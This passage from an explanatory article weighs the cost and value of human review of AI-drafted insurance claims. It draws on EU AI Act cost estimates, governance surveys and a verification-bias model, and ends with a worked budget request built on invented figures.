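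The study's table for the €23,000 understates the outside body's charge for examining human oversight. It lists €1,600, but six hours at the stated €400 an hour cost €2,400. The listed charges for the five requirements add up to only €14,400, although the €18,200 total matches the hours and rates. With the corrected charge and €960 for paperwork, certifying human oversight costs €3,360.

Meeting all five requirements proposed in the EU's AI Act would cost €29,277, or 17% of the system's value, according to a study led by the think tank CEPS. The Center for Data Innovation, a US policy group, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the group had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. CEPS expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk and therefore subject to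 these rules, and the full 17% applied only to firms that met none of the requirements already. Allowing for existing practice reduced the 17% to 11% by 2025.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives a still lower estimate, with compliance costing up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI and verification another 2–5%. For a €170,000 system, complying with all the requirements would cost up to €6,800 to €8,500, about what Renda and colleagues allowed for human oversight alone. Organisations can therefore cite official-looking estimates to support either a large or a small compliance budget.

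### What organisations spend now

Newer figures mostly describe "AI governance", which covers policies, committees, audits and software as well as people who check outputs. Slater-Robins thinks governance probably costs companies less than AI usage fees and licences do.

IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that 77% of organisations are working on AI governance, including over 85% of those that use AI. "Working on" could mean anything from a draft policy to a full department.

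Oversight work often goes to people who already have another job. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80% of respondents had taken on duties besides privacy, and 68% of those, or about 54% of all respondents, had taken on AI governance. Privacy teams also seem to be shrinking. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found a median team of five, down from eight a year earlier. The two surveys asked different people, so they do not prove that any particular team has more work and fewer staff, but that seems likely in many firms.

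Spending on AI appears to be growing faster than the rules for using it. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports an event organiser's survey of 185 business-transformation leaders. The share of organisations increasing their investment in AI-led transformation rose by 46% in a year, while the share with an AI governance policy rose by 7%, to 46%. Another 27% had no policy and no plans for one. EconoTimes cites a survey by IBM, which sells governance products, in which 77% of technology executives said AI adoption had outpaced governance.

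Governance budgets are rising, but more money doesn't guarantee more control. *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* (Kelly, 2026) describes a surge in British spending on governance and security. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey by DNSFilter, a web-filtering vendor, and describes staff using AI tools their employers had not approved.

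None of these surveys reports how many hours people spend checking AI decisions or how many errors they catch. An insurer that set its review budget by matching its competitors' governance spending would be copying a figure that may not include any spending on claims handlers.

### Measuring what the money buys

An insurer can estimate the value of its own reviews much better than it could from a survey. The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the handlers correct. If they correct 60 out of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The result may not apply to kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

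A blind second review can find those. A second handler decides the claim from the original documents, without seeing the AI's draft or the first handler's decision, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. A random sample of 500 finished claims would contain only about four missed errors and ten false overrides, too few to estimate either rate well. Re-examining the 316 drafts that handlers changed is cheaper and would expose nearly all the false overrides. In this example, 62% of the changes would be wrong. The team is still worth its cost, because an uncaught error costs four times as much as a false override.

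The insurer could measure the effect of review with a comparison group, by letting 1,000 randomly chosen claims go ahead unreviewed and later examining them alongside 1,000 reviewed ones. It would find about 20 wrong decisions in the unreviewed group and 28 in the reviewed group, because reviewers overturn more correct decisions than they fix wrong ones. But the 20 errors would cost €40,000, while the 28 would cost only about €26,000. A board that saw only the error counts could therefore close the review team even though it reduces losses.

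Such a comparison is fair only where errors are small and the insurer can undo them. It would be wrong to skip the review of cancer scans to find out how many tumours doctors would have missed, and the law may forbid skipping a required check. The insurer could limit the experiment to modest payments, exclude refusals, and have handlers check the comparison cases a few days after the decision takes effect and correct any mistakes.

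For rare, expensive errors, a log of near misses may be the best evidence available. Staff record each error caught before it did harm, what it might have cost, and whether a later safeguard would have stopped it anyway. If they catch ten drafts a year that would each have wrongly paid out over €100,000, that is better evidence of danger than a manager's guess. A fall in the number of entries is hard to interpret, because the system may have improved, staff may have stopped looking, or they may fear blame for reporting. Planting errors and checking whether staff catch them can help distinguish the first two explanations.

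### Why experience may never settle the question

Experienced reviewers may never find out whether a machine is better than they are, as de Véricourt and Gurkan show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, so a board may not be able to settle the question by asking them. In their model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy is done, a problem they call "verification bias".

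A claims handler looking for fraud has the same problem, because only an investigation reveals whether a claim is fraudulent. Suppose the handler knows that the insurer has bought one of two systems but not which one. The better system flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, the worse one flags 60% and 10%, and the handler's own accuracy is between theirs. Each fraud the system flags multiplies the odds that it is the better system by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), and each false alarm halves them (0.05/0.10).

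Suppose that 5% of claims are fraudulent, the insurer has bought the better system, and the handler investigates every claim the system flags. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 45 frauds and about 48 honest claims. Each fraud multiplies the handler's odds that the system is the better one by 1.5, but each honest claim halves them, so the handler concludes that it is probably the worse one. The handler misses the evidence in the system's favour because nobody investigated the roughly 900 honest claims it correctly let through.

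The handler then returns to investigating their own suspicions. These investigations show whether the system was right or wrong on each claim, including frauds it failed to flag, so they give a fairer picture and the handler's trust recovers. The handler starts following the system again, sees too many false alarms, and loses trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if cases that need action are rare enough. With these numbers, that means a fraud rate below about 8.7%.

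The handler can also make the opposite mistake. If the insurer has bought the worse system and more than about 22% of claims are fraudulent, the handler may become permanently convinced that it is the better one. Below that rate, the handler eventually recognises that it is worse.

These results assume that the handler would follow a system known to be better, overrule one known to be worse, and draw no conclusion from the claims nobody investigates. A statistician with access to the logs could do better, for example by noticing how many claims the system flags. Still, a handler who keeps overruling a good system may not be stubborn or hostile to machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* quotes Gurkan's advice that people should learn from machines constantly, "not just selectively". The insurer could do this by investigating a small random sample of the claims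 that both the handler and the system would have paid.

### Other uses for the money

Even a review team that earns more than it costs may not be the best use of the money. An automated checker, which could be a second AI system or a set of fixed rules, can examine every draft for very little. If the checker and the handler make independent mistakes, the share of drafts that still contain an error after both have looked is:

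p(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Here p is the AI error rate, d₁ is the handler's catch rate and d₂ is the checker's. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the handler and checker each catch 60% of the errors they see, 0.32% of drafts remain wrong. This leaves 32 errors in 10,000 claims, compared with 80 if the handler works alone.

But handlers and checkers often find the same errors easy. Suppose 100 of the 200 errors are obvious, such as a payment with an extra zero, and the other 100 are hidden, such as a missing policy clause. The handler and the checker each catch 95% of the obvious errors and 25% of the hidden ones, so each still catches 60% overall. Together they miss almost none of the obvious errors but 56 of the hidden ones (100 × 0.75²), whereas the formula predicted 32 missed errors in total. In general, the share left is p[(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + k], where k is the covariance between the handler's misses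 and the checker's, a measure of how strongly they occur on the same errors. Here k is 0.1225. If both caught the same errors, 80 would remain and the checker would add nothing.

The insurer can estimate k by giving both the same planted errors and counting how many neither catches. The test should include hidden errors, since almost any pair would look excellent on obvious ones alone.

Using the checker to select which drafts handlers review may be more useful. Suppose it flags 60% of errors and 5% of correct drafts, and costs €0.10 a claim. Handlers then review 610 drafts instead of 10,000. If they catch 60% of the flagged errors, the arrangement gains about €133,000 a year, compared with €62,000 for full review. However, it misses 128 errors instead of 80, and claimants bear most of the cost of those errors.

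Narrower permissions, such as a lower cap on automatic payments, limit the harm from an error without requiring anyone to spot it. Their main drawback is that they delay legitimate large claims, but the insurer can easily measure that delay.

Making decisions easier to reverse reduces the loss from each error. Suppose the insurer reopens any refused claim after a phone call, and this cuts the average loss from €2,000 to €1,500. With 200 errors a year and no other review, that saves €100,000, minus the cost of handling the calls. Reopening claims also reduces the gain from reviewing every claim from €62,000 to €2,000. When budgeting for human review, an organisation should therefore estimate its value with the cheaper safeguards already in place. Otherwise, the estimate will include losses that those safeguards would have prevented.

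The insurer could also keep money in reserve and pay for mistakes as they emerge. If it could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, a €1 million reserve costs €50,000 a year in lost returns. A reserve is sensible for errors that the insurer can afford and money can repair. But it doesn't prevent errors, and customers who never discover a mistake receive no compensation.

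### A one-page case for the insurer

Here is a budget request that the claims department could put to the insurer's board, using the same invented figures.

The department requests €95,000 for next year. Of this, €80,000 pays for handlers to spend six minutes checking each of 10,000 burst-pipe claims. The other €15,000 pays for 100 planted errors and about 800 blind second reviews.

The request assumes that 2% of the AI system's drafts are wrong, with each uncaught error costing €2,000, and that handlers wrongly overturn 2% of correct drafts, each costing €500. Perhaps one draft in 100,000 also contains an error that could lead to a much larger loss. The table shows the budget's yearly gain or loss for different catch rates and sizes of that rare loss.

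| Catch rate | No rare loss | €1 million | €5 million | €50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −€113,000 | −€93,000 | −€13,000 | €887,000 |
| 40% | −€33,000 | €7,000 | €167,000 | €1,967,000 |
| 60% | €47,000 | €107,000 | €347,000 | €3,047,000 |
| 80% | €127,000 | €207,000 | €527,000 | €4,127,000 |
| Needed to break even | 48% | 39% | 21% | 4% |

The request relies on the "no rare loss" column. In a trial, handlers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, so their true catch rate could be as low as 50%, just above the 48% they need. The other columns assume that handlers catch rare errors as often as ordinary ones, which the trial did not test. If they catch none of the rare errors, the gain is the same as in the "no rare loss" column, however large the rare loss. With a rare loss of €50 million, a team that caught only 4% of errors would still appear to pay for itself, so the board should be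 suspicious of any request that depends on such a figure.

Most of the benefit goes to customers. If the insurer counts only its own quarter of the loss from ordinary errors, the oversight budget costs €133,000 a year more than it saves at a 60% catch rate. The board should approve the budget only if it accepts responsibility for customers' losses or expects courts and regulators to make the insurer pay for them.

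Before the next request, the department will test an automated checker on old claims with known correct outcomes. If the checker flags at least 60% of the errors and no more than 5% of the correct drafts, handlers will review only flagged drafts and a small random sample of the rest. If the checker misses either target and the handlers' measured catch rate falls below 48%, the department will stop reviewing every claim and spend the money on making appeals easier.
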